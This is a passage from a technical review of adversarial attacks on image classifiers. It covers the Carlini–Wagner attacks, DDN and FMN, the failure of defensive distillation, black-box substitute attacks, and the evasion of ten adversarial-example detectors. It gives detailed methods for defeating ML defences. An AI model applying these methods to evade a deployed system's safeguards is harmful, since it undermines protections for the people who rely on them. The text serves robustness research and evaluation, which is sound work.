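4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, and repeat until it fails.

The L0 attack returns the last successful image. In the two-pixel example, the L2 attack first changes the pixels by (0.12, 0.16). The first pixel contributes less (3 × 0.12 = 0.36, compared with 4 × 0.16 = 0.64), so the L0 attack freezes it. The second run changes only the second pixel, by 0.25. Once that pixel is frozen too, nothing is left to change, and the attack returns the one-pixel solution. Ranking pixels only by the size of their change would be simpler, but it resulted in 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

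JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty set of pixels and adding to it. Carlini and Wagner think shrinking the set works better because a complete adversarial example shows which pixels are useless, while growing the set requires guessing which pixels will become useful later. Their method is still greedy and never unfreezes a pixel, so it can miss the smallest set. For each run, they start with c at about 10⁻⁴ and double it until the L2 attack succeeds or c passes a limit such as 10¹⁰. To save time, they start each run from the previous solution.

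### The L∞ attack

The L∞ distance has a nonzero gradient only for the pixel with the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. The penalty reduces the first change but not the second, which may grow until it is the largest. The next step then penalises the second pixel and not the first. When Carlini and Wagner minimised the L∞ distance directly, gradient descent oscillated in this way and made little progress.

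They replaced the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,f(x+\delta)+\sum_i \max(|\delta_i|-\tau,\ 0).$$

All the large changes now shrink together. The threshold τ starts at 1. If the search finds an adversarial example in which every change is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution; otherwise it stops. It chooses c as the L0 attack does, starting with a low value and doubling it.

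In the two-pixel example, the smallest L∞ distortion that produces an adversarial example is 1/7, about 0.143. The threshold starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 at each reduction, so after 18 reductions it is 0.150. An adversarial example still exists within that limit, but not within the next one, 0.135. The attack therefore ends with a distortion of at most 0.150, which is within about 5% of the smallest possible.

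### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet images that the Inception v3 network classified correctly. To make the comparison fair, they searched for the smallest ε that worked for FGSM and its iterated version, and let JSMA change as many pixels as necessary. They ran JSMA on both the logits and the probabilities.

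The table gives mean distortions for the average target label, excluding failed attempts. An attack succeeded every time unless a success rate follows in brackets.

| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| | JSMA, logits | 56 | 58 | none found |
| | JSMA, probabilities | 45 | 110 | none found |
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
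| L∞ | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| | Iterated FGSM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

The L0 attack improved most clearly on its predecessor, JSMA. It changed about a third as many pixels as the better version of JSMA on MNIST, and less than a quarter as many on CIFAR-10. JSMA could not run on ImageNet, because examining every pair of inputs would take about 2³⁶ operations per step. The L0 attack changed 410 pixels there, less than 0.5% of the image, compared with 16 pixels, or 2%, on MNIST.

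Papernot's group had used JSMA to make a network classify an all-black image as each of the ten digits, and reported that people could clearly recognise a 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the results. When Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their own attacks, none of the digits were recognisable, which showed that JSMA had changed the images far more than the misclassification required.

Under the L∞ metric, the new attack easily beat FGSM, but iterated FGSM was about as good on the two smaller datasets. For the easiest target label on CIFAR-10, iterated FGSM found a smaller mean distortion, 0.0078 against 0.0092. On ImageNet, all three L∞ attacks had a mean distortion of 0.004 when any wrong label counted as success. The new attack did better on difficult targets. For the hardest ImageNet label, its mean distortion was 0.01, against 0.03 for iterated FGSM, which also failed 2% of the time.

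Carlini and Wagner write that they can make a network give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is a change of one level out of 256, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The claim can't hold for every image and label, because their own attacks needed average changes of 1.5 levels for an average target label and 2.5 for the hardest. Changes of two or three levels would still be too small for anyone to notice.

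The L2 comparison uses a different older method for each type of attack. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the first version of the paper reports a mean distortion of 3.13 for L-BFGS, which failed 17% of the time, and 0.31 for the new attack. For untargeted attacks, DeepFool's mean distortion was 2.11 on MNIST, compared with 1.36 for the new attack. The corresponding means were 0.85 and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, and 0.91 and 0.32 on ImageNet.

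Rony and colleagues later reran DeepFool from a public library and found a much smaller gap between the two attacks. On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion was 0.18 for DeepFool and 0.15 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On ImageNet, DeepFool did better, with 0.38 against 0.47, although it failed on 1.5% of the images. DeepFool needed about 41 gradients per image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 21,309. The size of the Carlini–Wagner attack's advantage on undefended networks therefore depends a good deal on the implementation of DeepFool.

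The same two attacks gave very different results on a defended network. Rony and colleagues tested Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network with an L2 limit of 1.5. Its robust accuracy was 93.1% under DeepFool and 73.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Comparing the two attacks only on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this 20-point gap.

The Carlini–Wagner attacks are slower than earlier ones. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L0 attack is 2 to 10 times slower than an optimised JSMA. Their L2 and L∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, and about 10 times slower than iterated FGSM. They declined to publish exact times because they had written only some of the attacks to run in parallel on a graphics processor. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for someone who wants to fool one classifier once, but slow for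 an evaluator with thousands of images and too slow for adversarial training.

### Faster attacks with the same aim

Most of the cost comes from repeating the whole search for each value of c. Rony and colleagues removed c altogether in an attack called Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). It keeps the perturbation at a fixed length ε and changes that length as it goes. In each round it

1. takes a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, after scaling the gradient to length 1;
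2. reduces ε by 5% if the current image is adversarial, and increases it by 5% if not;
3. stretches or shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε and clips the pixels to the valid range.

The gradient sets only the direction, so it no longer matters that cross-entropy's slope is tiny in some places and large in others. The unbounded loss doesn't drive the image away either, because the label alone decides whether ε grows or shrinks. In the two-pixel example, ignoring the pixel limits, ε starts at 1 and falls to 0.2034 after about thirty rounds. It then moves back and forth across the boundary, taking the values 0.1932, 0.2029, 0.1927 and 0.2024. Each pair of steps multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the adversarial lengths slowly approach 0.2.

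Rony and colleagues compared 100 rounds of DDN with the full Carlini–Wagner attack, which used 9 values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. Both made untargeted attacks on 1,000 images:

| Dataset | Attack | Mean L2 distortion | Gradients per image | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 1.396 | 54,007 | 857 s |
| | DDN | 1.456 | 100 | 1.5 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.154 | 36,009 | 1,793 s |
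| | DDN | 0.150 | 100 | 4.7 s |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 0.469 | 21,309 | 35.5 hours |
| | DDN | 0.383 | 100 | 10 minutes |

DDN missed 0.4% of the ImageNet images in 100 rounds and none in 300. When the Carlini–Wagner attack was cut to 100 steps, it succeeded against the hardest target label on MNIST 31.7% of the time with a fixed c and 69.9% with four values of c, while DDN always succeeded. Readers therefore learn little from a reported test with "the Carlini–Wagner attack" unless the paper also gives the number of steps and the values of c.

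On Mądry's MNIST network at the same L2 limit of 1.5, DDN with 1,000 rounds lowered the robust accuracy to 69.9%, about three points below the Carlini–Wagner figure. Keeping the best result of DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN for each image lowered it to 67.3%, so the strongest single attack missed some adversarial examples that another attack found. Only a mathematical proof can settle how far such results lie from the true minimum.

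DDN works only for L2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to L0, L∞ and L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Its attack, FMN, also alternates between moving the image and adjusting ε, but it uses the logit margin as its loss, as Carlini and Wagner's attacks do, whereas DDN uses cross-entropy. FMN treats ε as an upper limit and lets the perturbation be shorter, because always stretching it to full length hampers the search in distances other than L2. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates ε with DeepFool's linear formula, which is exact in the two-pixel example. The adjustments to ε become smaller over time, which reduces the hopping across the boundary.

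Pintor and colleagues gave each attack about 1,000 queries per run and tuned its settings for each image. On an undefended MNIST network, the median L2 distortion was 1.41 for FMN and 1.49 for Carlini–Wagner. On Mądry's adversarially trained network, it was 1.23 for FMN and 4.22 for Carlini–Wagner. In these tests Carlini–Wagner ran for at most 250 steps at each of 9 values of c, far fewer than Carlini and Wagner used. But even when Rony and colleagues ran the attack at full length, on what appears to be the same adversarially trained network, its median distortion was 2.11, about 70% above FMN's.

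On another defended MNIST network, however, DDN found a smaller median L2 distortion than FMN, 0.79 against 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images are the cause, and they concede that in L2 and L∞ FMN is only comparable to the best alternatives. FMN's results also depend on its settings, and *Hyperparameter Optimization for Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks* (*HO-FMN*, 2024) addresses how to tune them.

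Attacks of this kind record a distortion for each image, so one run estimates the robust accuracy at every ε, while PGD needs a new run for each ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds an evaluation method on this. It starts from seven attacks that look for the smallest distortion and selects the combination that lowers robustness most for a given amount of computation. The seven include DDN and FMN but not the original Carlini–Wagner attack. The combinations selected for L0, L1 and L∞ included FMN. The L2 combination used three other methods, and none of the combinations included DDN.

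Each run in that study could use at most 1,000 forward and backward passes through the network, while a full Carlini–Wagner search takes tens of thousands. Pintor and Biggio, two of FMN's designers, also worked on *Adversarial Frontiers*, so its choice of candidates is not independent evidence about the older attack. One study also does not show how many evaluators still ran the original attack in 2025 and 2026.

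## Why defensive distillation failed

Defensive distillation trains a network at a high temperature and deploys it at temperature 1. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner traced the failure of earlier attacks to this switch, which makes the deployed network's logits so large that its gradients are too small for a computer to represent. The adversarial examples still exist, and on MNIST they are almost as close to the original images as they are without distillation.

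### Logits a hundred times too large

When a network trains at T = 100, the softmax receives the logits Z divided by 100. The probabilities can match the labels only if Z/100 becomes as large as Z would be in an ordinary network, so training makes the logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by measuring the L1 norm of the logits, which is the sum of their absolute values. It averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, with standard deviations across images of 6.4 and 457.

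Deployment removes the division by 100 but keeps the large logits. The softmax then saturates: it gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0. With two classes whose logits differ by g, every slope of the probabilities contains the factor

$$F_1F_2 = \frac{e^{-g}}{(1+e^{-g})^2}.$$

A gap of 8 gives a factor of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is small but usable. If distillation increases the gap to 800, the factor falls to about 10⁻³⁴⁷. The smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ in 64-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores zero in either case. The slopes of the logits are also 100 times larger, but multiplying them by the stored factor still gives zero.

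An attacker can repair this by dividing the logits by T before computing the gradient:

$$\hat F(x) = \text{softmax}\big(Z(x)/T\big).$$

Dividing the logits by 100 reduces the gap from 800 to 8 again, and the factor returns to 3 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the rescaled network gives every image the same label as the deployed one. Any adversarial example for one is therefore an adversarial example for the other. In the two-pixel example from the first section, multiplying the logits by 100 turns the margin into −100 + 300δ₁ + 400δ₂, but the L2 distance from the image to the boundary is still 0.2.

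### What became of the 1/T argument

The defence's designers had assumed fixed logits when they argued that the factor 1/T shrinks the Jacobian, but training does not keep the logits fixed. Suppose the distilled logits are Z = Tu, where u has the size of ordinary logits. At the training temperature, an entry is then

$$\frac{1}{T}\,F_i\Big(T\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\,T\frac{\partial u_l}{\partial x_j}\Big) = F_i\Big(\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial u_l}{\partial x_j}\Big).$$

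The temperature cancels, so the weights do not carry any reduced sensitivity into deployment. Once T is set back to 1, the entry is T times the expression on the right, with probabilities computed from the much larger logits Tu. Far from a decision boundary, these probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the entry vanishes. On a boundary between two classes, F₁F₂ is 1/4 at any temperature, and the slopes are T times as steep as in an ordinary network. The deployed network's output is therefore flat almost everywhere and very steep at the boundary, which is roughly the opposite of the smooth function the designers intended.

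This explains the tiny slopes the designers had measured on CIFAR-10. Another of their results had already pointed to saturation. They averaged the probability that the deployed network gave to the correct label, counting misclassified images as 0. At T = 20 the average was 81.06% and the network's accuracy was 81.39%, so it gave its correct answers an average probability of about 99.6%. The designers saw the higher confidence as a benefit.

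Carlini and Wagner also doubt the original motivation for defensive distillation, which was that reducing overfitting might remove small blind spots where adversarial examples lie. Reducing overfitting would not help if adversarial examples come from the largely linear behaviour of networks, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued. Carlini and Wagner found some support for this view in ordinary networks, where the logit of the target class rose almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9.

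### Why the earlier attacks stopped

L-BFGS and DeepFool failed because the gradient of the probabilities was almost always zero, which left the attacks with no direction to move in. The L-BFGS optimiser itself was adequate, and the attack worked again when Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with their logit-based objective. They report that dividing the logits by T would also fix the attack.

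JSMA, the attack that changes a few pixels completely, failed in the same way when it used probabilities, which is how the original evaluation ran it. The attack looks for a pair of pixels that raises the target's probability, and it finds none if all slopes are zero.

The version of JSMA that uses logits has no vanishing gradients, but it also fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to JSMA treating logit changes of the same size as equally important, whatever their effect on the output. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class with a probability of practically zero, while lowering the largest logit from 10 to 0 can change the label. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, JSMA will not select that pixel, although the second increase has no practical effect. They argue that distillation makes this problem worse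 by making the logits larger.

That explanation seems incomplete. If distillation only multiplied every logit by 100, JSMA's two sums, α and β, would also be 100 times larger. Their signs and the ranking of the pixel pairs would stay the same, so JSMA would choose the same pixels as on an ordinary network. Distillation must also change the logits relative to one another, perhaps those of the unlikely classes, which soft labels constrain much more than hard labels do.

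### The first break

The July 2016 note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, needed only small changes to JSMA. Carlini and Wagner used the softmax probabilities, divided the logits by T first, and scored pixels by α − β instead of the product. They also found that they could search single pixels instead of pairs without losing accuracy, which made the attack several hundred times cheaper. In each round it changes the pixel

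$$p^* = \arg\max_p\ \Big(2\,\frac{\partial \hat F_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat F_j}{\partial x_p}\Big).$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum on the right is zero and the rule amounts to picking the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. Pairs were unnecessary because any pixel that raises the target's probability lowers the combined probability of the other classes by the same amount, and so passes both of JSMA's tests alone.

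On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The original evaluation had reported a success rate of 0.45% with the same pixel limit. The attack also worked at other temperatures from 1 to 100.

Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the distilled network was less robust. Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had modified the attack to work on distilled networks. They conclude only that distillation made the network no more secure.

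They advised designers to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defence. Attacks on defensive distillation failed for a superficial reason, which an attacker who knew the temperature could remove with one division.

### The stronger attacks

A month later, Carlini and Wagner's L0, L2 and L∞ attacks measured the defence's robustness more accurately. Their objective uses the difference between two logits, whose slope does not vanish when the softmax saturates. Larger logits only make that slope steeper, and the search for c compensates by choosing a smaller c. In the two-pixel example, the smallest c that reaches the boundary falls from 0.08 to 0.0008, but the attack still ends at the same point.

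Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at T = 100, with the architecture from the original evaluation. All three attacks succeeded on every image. The table compares the mean distortion for an average target label with their results on ordinary networks:

| Dataset | Distance | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 19% |
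| | L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| | L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 (pixels) | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| | L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| | L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

They write that distillation "provides only marginal value" and that their L∞ attack performs about equally well on distilled and undistilled networks. This fairly describes the MNIST results but understates the change on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distortions nearly doubled. For the hardest target label, the mean L∞ distortion doubled from 0.019 to 0.038.

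The CIFAR-10 perturbations are still tiny. An L2 distortion of 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values changes each by about 3 levels out of 255, compared with about 1.5 for a distortion of 0.33. The distilled network may be slightly more robust, or the attack may be worse at finding the smallest distortion on it, since both figures are only upper bounds. The increase could also come from variation between training runs. Carlini and Wagner don't report repeated runs that would distinguish these explanations.

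The experiment on temperature is more telling. They trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked them with both JSMA and their L2 attack. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, just as the designers had found. The mean distortion of the L2 attack did not change with temperature; the correlation was −0.05. Raising the temperature therefore made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial examples any farther away. (All these networks were distilled and trained on MNIST, so the result does not settle whether distillation helped a little on CIFAR-10.)

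### Adversarial examples made on other networks

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients by crafting adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferring them to the distilled one. An example that barely crosses the ordinary network's decision boundary may not transfer, because the distilled network's boundary lies elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner therefore raised κ, the margin by which their attack requires the target label's logit to exceed all others.

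They first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20 and then stayed near 100%. When they distilled the second network at T = 100, transfer still reached 100%, but only at κ = 40.

Since κ is defined on the logits of the undefended network, saturation in the distilled one can't affect it. The higher threshold is therefore some evidence that distillation moved the boundaries, but it can't be converted directly into a distance. The test also doesn't show how small the perturbations can be, because raising κ usually makes them larger. Carlini and Wagner recommend the test for any new defence, even one that blocks gradients completely. If adversarial examples still transfer to the defended network, the defence can't protect it, because an attacker can always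 train an undefended network and generate them there.

The substitute-network attack of Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles*, needs even less access. The attacker sees only the label that the target network gives to each image, and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a small set of images, such as 100 handwritten digits, and ask the target network to label them.
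2. Train a substitute network on these labels.
3. From each image, make a new one by moving every pixel by 0.1, up or down according to the sign of the substitute's slope for the label the target gave.
4. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the set and train the substitute again.

The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images test the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, because matching the target matters most there. The attacker then runs FGSM, the one-step attack, on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target.

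The substitute doesn't have to be very accurate. Papernot and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted, without knowing its architecture or weights. Their substitute classified only 81.2% of test digits correctly, but 84.24% of the images they made with it at ε = 0.3 fooled the MetaMind classifier.

FGSM failed when run directly on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. At all three temperatures it succeeded when the adversarial examples were crafted on a substitute model instead, so the direct attack had missed adversarial examples that existed.

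"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences of this kind, which produce a model without useful gradients. Its simplest example replaces a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. Hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive does not remove the sensitivity, and an attacker can discover those directions from another model. Four of the paper's six authors had also designed defensive distillation.

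They found the same pattern in adversarial training with small FGSM perturbations. A network trained at ε = 0.15 misclassified 10.12% of FGSM examples made directly on it at ε = 0.3, but 38.54% of those made on a substitute. When they trained at ε = 0.3 instead, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that training against larger perturbations prevented the black-box attack. However, this comparison used only FGSM, so it does not show that the network would have resisted PGD.

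The Boundary Attack uses no gradients. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original image in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports perturbation sizes of 3.6 × 10⁻³ on an ordinary MNIST network and 4.2 × 10⁻³ on a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, the sizes were 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ respectively. FGSM failed on both distilled networks.

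The paper calls the perturbation sizes on ordinary and distilled networks "fairly similar", although the CIFAR-10 figure more than doubled. The numbers look like squared L2 distances divided by the number of inputs, because the first would then correspond to an L2 distortion of about 1.7, close to what Carlini and Wagner found. If so, distillation increased the L2 distortion by about 8% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. An attack that ignores gradients also found a larger increase on CIFAR-10, which makes it more plausible that distillation slightly improved robustness there.

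### Why did FGSM still fail?

One result does not fit the diagnosis. FGSM at first failed on distilled networks because the gradient was zero, but Carlini and Wagner write that it still failed after division by T, and they could not explain why. They give no success rate, and the report they cite, by Papernot and McDaniel, describes tests of FGSM on distilled networks but does not mention rescaling.

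If distillation only multiplied a network's logits by 100, dividing them by 100 would undo the change, and FGSM should then fool the distilled network about as often as it fools an ordinary one. It did not, which is a second sign, after JSMA's failure on logits, that distillation does more than enlarge the logits.

Papernot and colleagues suggested that distillation stops FGSM by reducing the gradients near training images. Small gradients alone can't be the reason, because FGSM uses only their signs. It moves a pixel by the full ε whether the slope is 1 or 10⁻³⁰, unless the computer rounds the slope to zero. The distilled networks also can't have been robust to all perturbations of this kind, since FGSM examples made on a substitute network fooled them. One possible explanation, which no one seems to have confirmed, is that the gradient at the original image points in a direction that helps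 the attack little over a distance as large as ε. That would defeat a single large step but not an attack that recomputes the gradient as it goes.

Whether the attack has a target may also matter. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that simpler targeted attacks, older than Carlini and Wagner's, also get past defensive distillation, and argues that the defence is inherently unable to stop targeted attacks. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss offers a possible reason. For any label k it is

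$$\nabla_x\big(-\log F_k\big) = \sum_l F_l\,\nabla_x Z_l - \nabla_x Z_k.$$

An untargeted attack uses the correct label y. When the softmax saturates, F_y is 1 and the other probabilities are 0, so the two terms of the loss gradient cancel and the gradient vanishes. A targeted attack uses the target t instead, which leaves the slope of Z_y minus the slope of Z_t, and saturation doesn't shrink this difference. However, the targeted attack works only if the program computes the loss directly from the logits. If it computes F_t first, the result is zero, which has no usable logarithm. Two researchers could therefore run what they both call targeted FGSM on the same distilled network and get opposite results. This doesn't explain why FGSM failed after Carlini and Wagner had rescaled the logits.

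### The designers' reply

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could now evade their defence, either by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended substitute model or by using optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. They attributed the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking and wrote that the defence had destroyed the gradients that FGSM and JSMA need, "instead of reducing the model's error". They also acknowledged that the defence was numerically unstable.

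The new version still trains two networks and uses the first to label images for the second, but both now run at T = 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the enlarged logits. It also drops the soft labels for similar classes, which the designers had once credited with the protection. The labels instead include a measure of the first network's uncertainty.

They obtain this measure with dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons and normally serves only during training. They run the first network N times on each image with dropout on and compute the variance of the logits, σ(x), across these runs. The second network has one additional class for outliers, and its label for a training image is

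$$k_j(x) = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max} & \text{for the correct class,}\\ \alpha\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max} & \text{for the outlier class,}\\ 0 & \text{for every other class.}\end{cases}$$

Here σ_max is the largest variance in the training set, and α sets the weight of the uncertainty. With α = 0.9, an image with half the maximum variance gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. This labelling is meant to make the second network put adversarial examples, which lie away from the training images, into the outlier class.

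Another term in the training loss is meant to protect against very small perturbations. It depends on the difference between the correct label's logit and the largest other logit, up to a limit of 40. As printed, the term is constant for every correctly classified image and would have no effect on training. The formula probably contains a sign error, and the intended term presumably lowers the loss as the correct label's lead grows. But a lead of 40 makes the factor F₁F₂ about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so if the term worked as intended, it could bring back some of the saturation that setting T to 1 had removed.

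Papernot and McDaniel tested the new defence on MNIST only. The defended network classified 97.28% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and put fewer than 1% in the outlier class. They attacked it with a version of FGSM, with JSMA and with an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. These attacks fooled the undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. They counted the defence as successful if the network either gave an adversarial example its original label or classified it as an outlier.

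Against FGSM and JSMA, the new network handled a large fraction of the adversarial examples with an L2 distortion below 4. Above 5, the perturbations began to change which digit a person would see. The optimisation attack still had an "evasion window" at confidence settings κ between 2 and 2.5, so the new version had a known weakness when it was published.

To check for gradient masking, Papernot and McDaniel also made adversarial examples on other networks, some undefended and some with the new defence, all with the same architecture and training data as the target. These examples fooled the target about as often as direct attacks did. Transferred FGSM examples had succeeded against the original defence where direct ones failed, so the evidence for the new defence is stronger. It does not rule out masking, since the direct and transferred attacks could both be weak. Papernot and McDaniel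 also don't describe any attack designed around the outlier class or the new labels, and they ran JSMA and the optimisation attack on fewer images because of the computation required. They called their evaluation preliminary.

There seems to be no well-known attack aimed specifically at the extended version. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes its outlier class and repeats its designers' claim that one appealing feature is that it does not require generating adversarial examples. This reduces the computation needed for training but is not evidence of robustness. Five years without a published break would be stronger evidence if attackers had spent that time trying to break the defence. The better-documented attempts of 2017 were against other defences, several of which also tried to detect adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly.

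## Ten detectors of adversarial examples, tested by attackers who knew of them

A detector scores how suspicious an image is and rejects it as adversarial if the score exceeds a threshold, so the classifier no longer has to label every image correctly. The attacker must then find an adversarial image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Many researchers expected detection to be easier than correct classification, and by May 2017 seven papers had proposed ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten.

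A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary images that it rejects. A lower threshold raises both rates, so neither is very informative about the detector's performance without the other.

### The ten proposals

Three groups trained a network to recognise adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues added a class for adversarial examples to the classifier itself, much like the outlier class in the extended version of defensive distillation. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network, and Metzen and colleagues attached a detector network to the classifier's inner layers.

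Three other detectors used principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, in decreasing order of how much the training images vary along each. Hendrycks and Gimpel looked for unusually large weights on the last patterns. Bhagoji and colleagues discarded the last patterns before classifying. Li and Li applied PCA to the network's inner layers instead of the image.

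Two detectors compared statistical distributions. Grosse's group tested whether a batch of images could have come from the same source as natural ones, while Feinman's group estimated how typical a single image is of its predicted class. The last two detectors relied on adversarial labels changing easily when the network or the image is disturbed. Feinman's group switched off random neurons, and Li and Li blurred the image.

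### Three attackers and one combined loss

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against three attackers who differed in what they knew. The unaware attacker does not know about the detector and attacks only the classifier. The fully informed attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. The partly informed attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data, so it must craft examples against a substitute and rely on them transferring to the real detector. Testing the partly informed attacker is useful only when the unaware one fails and the fully informed one succeeds, because an attacker who knows more can do at least as well as one who knows less.

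All the attacks were targeted and used Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which needs a single function to minimise. Let Z_F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logits for its N classes, and let Z_D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when it rejects the image. Carlini and Wagner combined them into an imaginary classifier G with one more class, "adversarial". G keeps the classifier's logits for the N ordinary classes and gives the extra class the logit

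$$G(x)_{N+1}=\big(1+Z_D(x)\big)\,\max_{k\le N}Z_F(x)_k.$$

If the largest logit is 10 and the detector's score is 0.2, the extra class gets 12 and wins. With a score of −0.2 it gets 8 and loses. (This works as long as the largest logit is positive.) The attack then minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}G(x')_i-G(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

The target class t has to score higher than every other class, including the extra one, so one optimisation fools both the classifier and the detector. G uses logits, as the original attack does, so that a single value of c can work for the whole search.

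The table gives the results for all ten detectors. An arrow shows how the mean L2 distortion changed from the undefended network to the defended one.

| Detector | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 98.5% caught (MNIST) | 2.05 → 2.26 (MNIST) |
| Separate network | 98% caught (MNIST) | 2.05 → 2.31 (MNIST) |
| Network on inner layers | 81% caught, 28% false positives (CIFAR-10) | 0.169 → 0.227 (CIFAR-10) |
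| PCA of the image | works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | evaded on MNIST |
| First PCA patterns only | – | less robust than an ordinary undefended network |
| PCA of inner layers | 62% caught, 37% false positives (MNIST, first stage) | – |
| Test on a whole batch | no difference found | – |
| Density estimate | works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.81 (MNIST) |
| Dropout | 75% caught (MNIST), 95% (CIFAR-10) | 2.05 → 3.68 (MNIST), about fivefold to 1.1 (CIFAR-10) |
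| Blurring | 80% no longer misclassified (MNIST) | no increase |

### Failure against an unaware attacker

Li and Li's detector examines the network's inner layers with a cascade of stages and accepts an image only if every stage accepts it. The detector works only if each stage almost never rejects a natural image. Li and Li had tested it on ImageNet with the old L-BFGS attack, and the first stage caught 80% of the adversarial examples with no false positives.

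Carlini and Wagner trained the detector on examples from their own attack and then tested it on the same attack. On MNIST, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 37% of natural images. Five stages with independent errors at this rate would together reject about 90% of natural images, and the whole cascade actually rejected 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat the original ImageNet test, arguing that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack.

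The detection rate of the network on inner layers also depends on the attack. The network detected 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, but the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train detected only 81% of examples from the stronger attack, with many false positives. They found it very hard to train, so a better version may exist. However, the fully informed attack did not depend on the detection rate being low, and it raised the distortion by only 34%.

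### Working on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10

Feinman's density estimate compares the output of the network's last hidden layer, h(x), with the outputs for the training images X_t that have the predicted label t:

$$\text{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\Big(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

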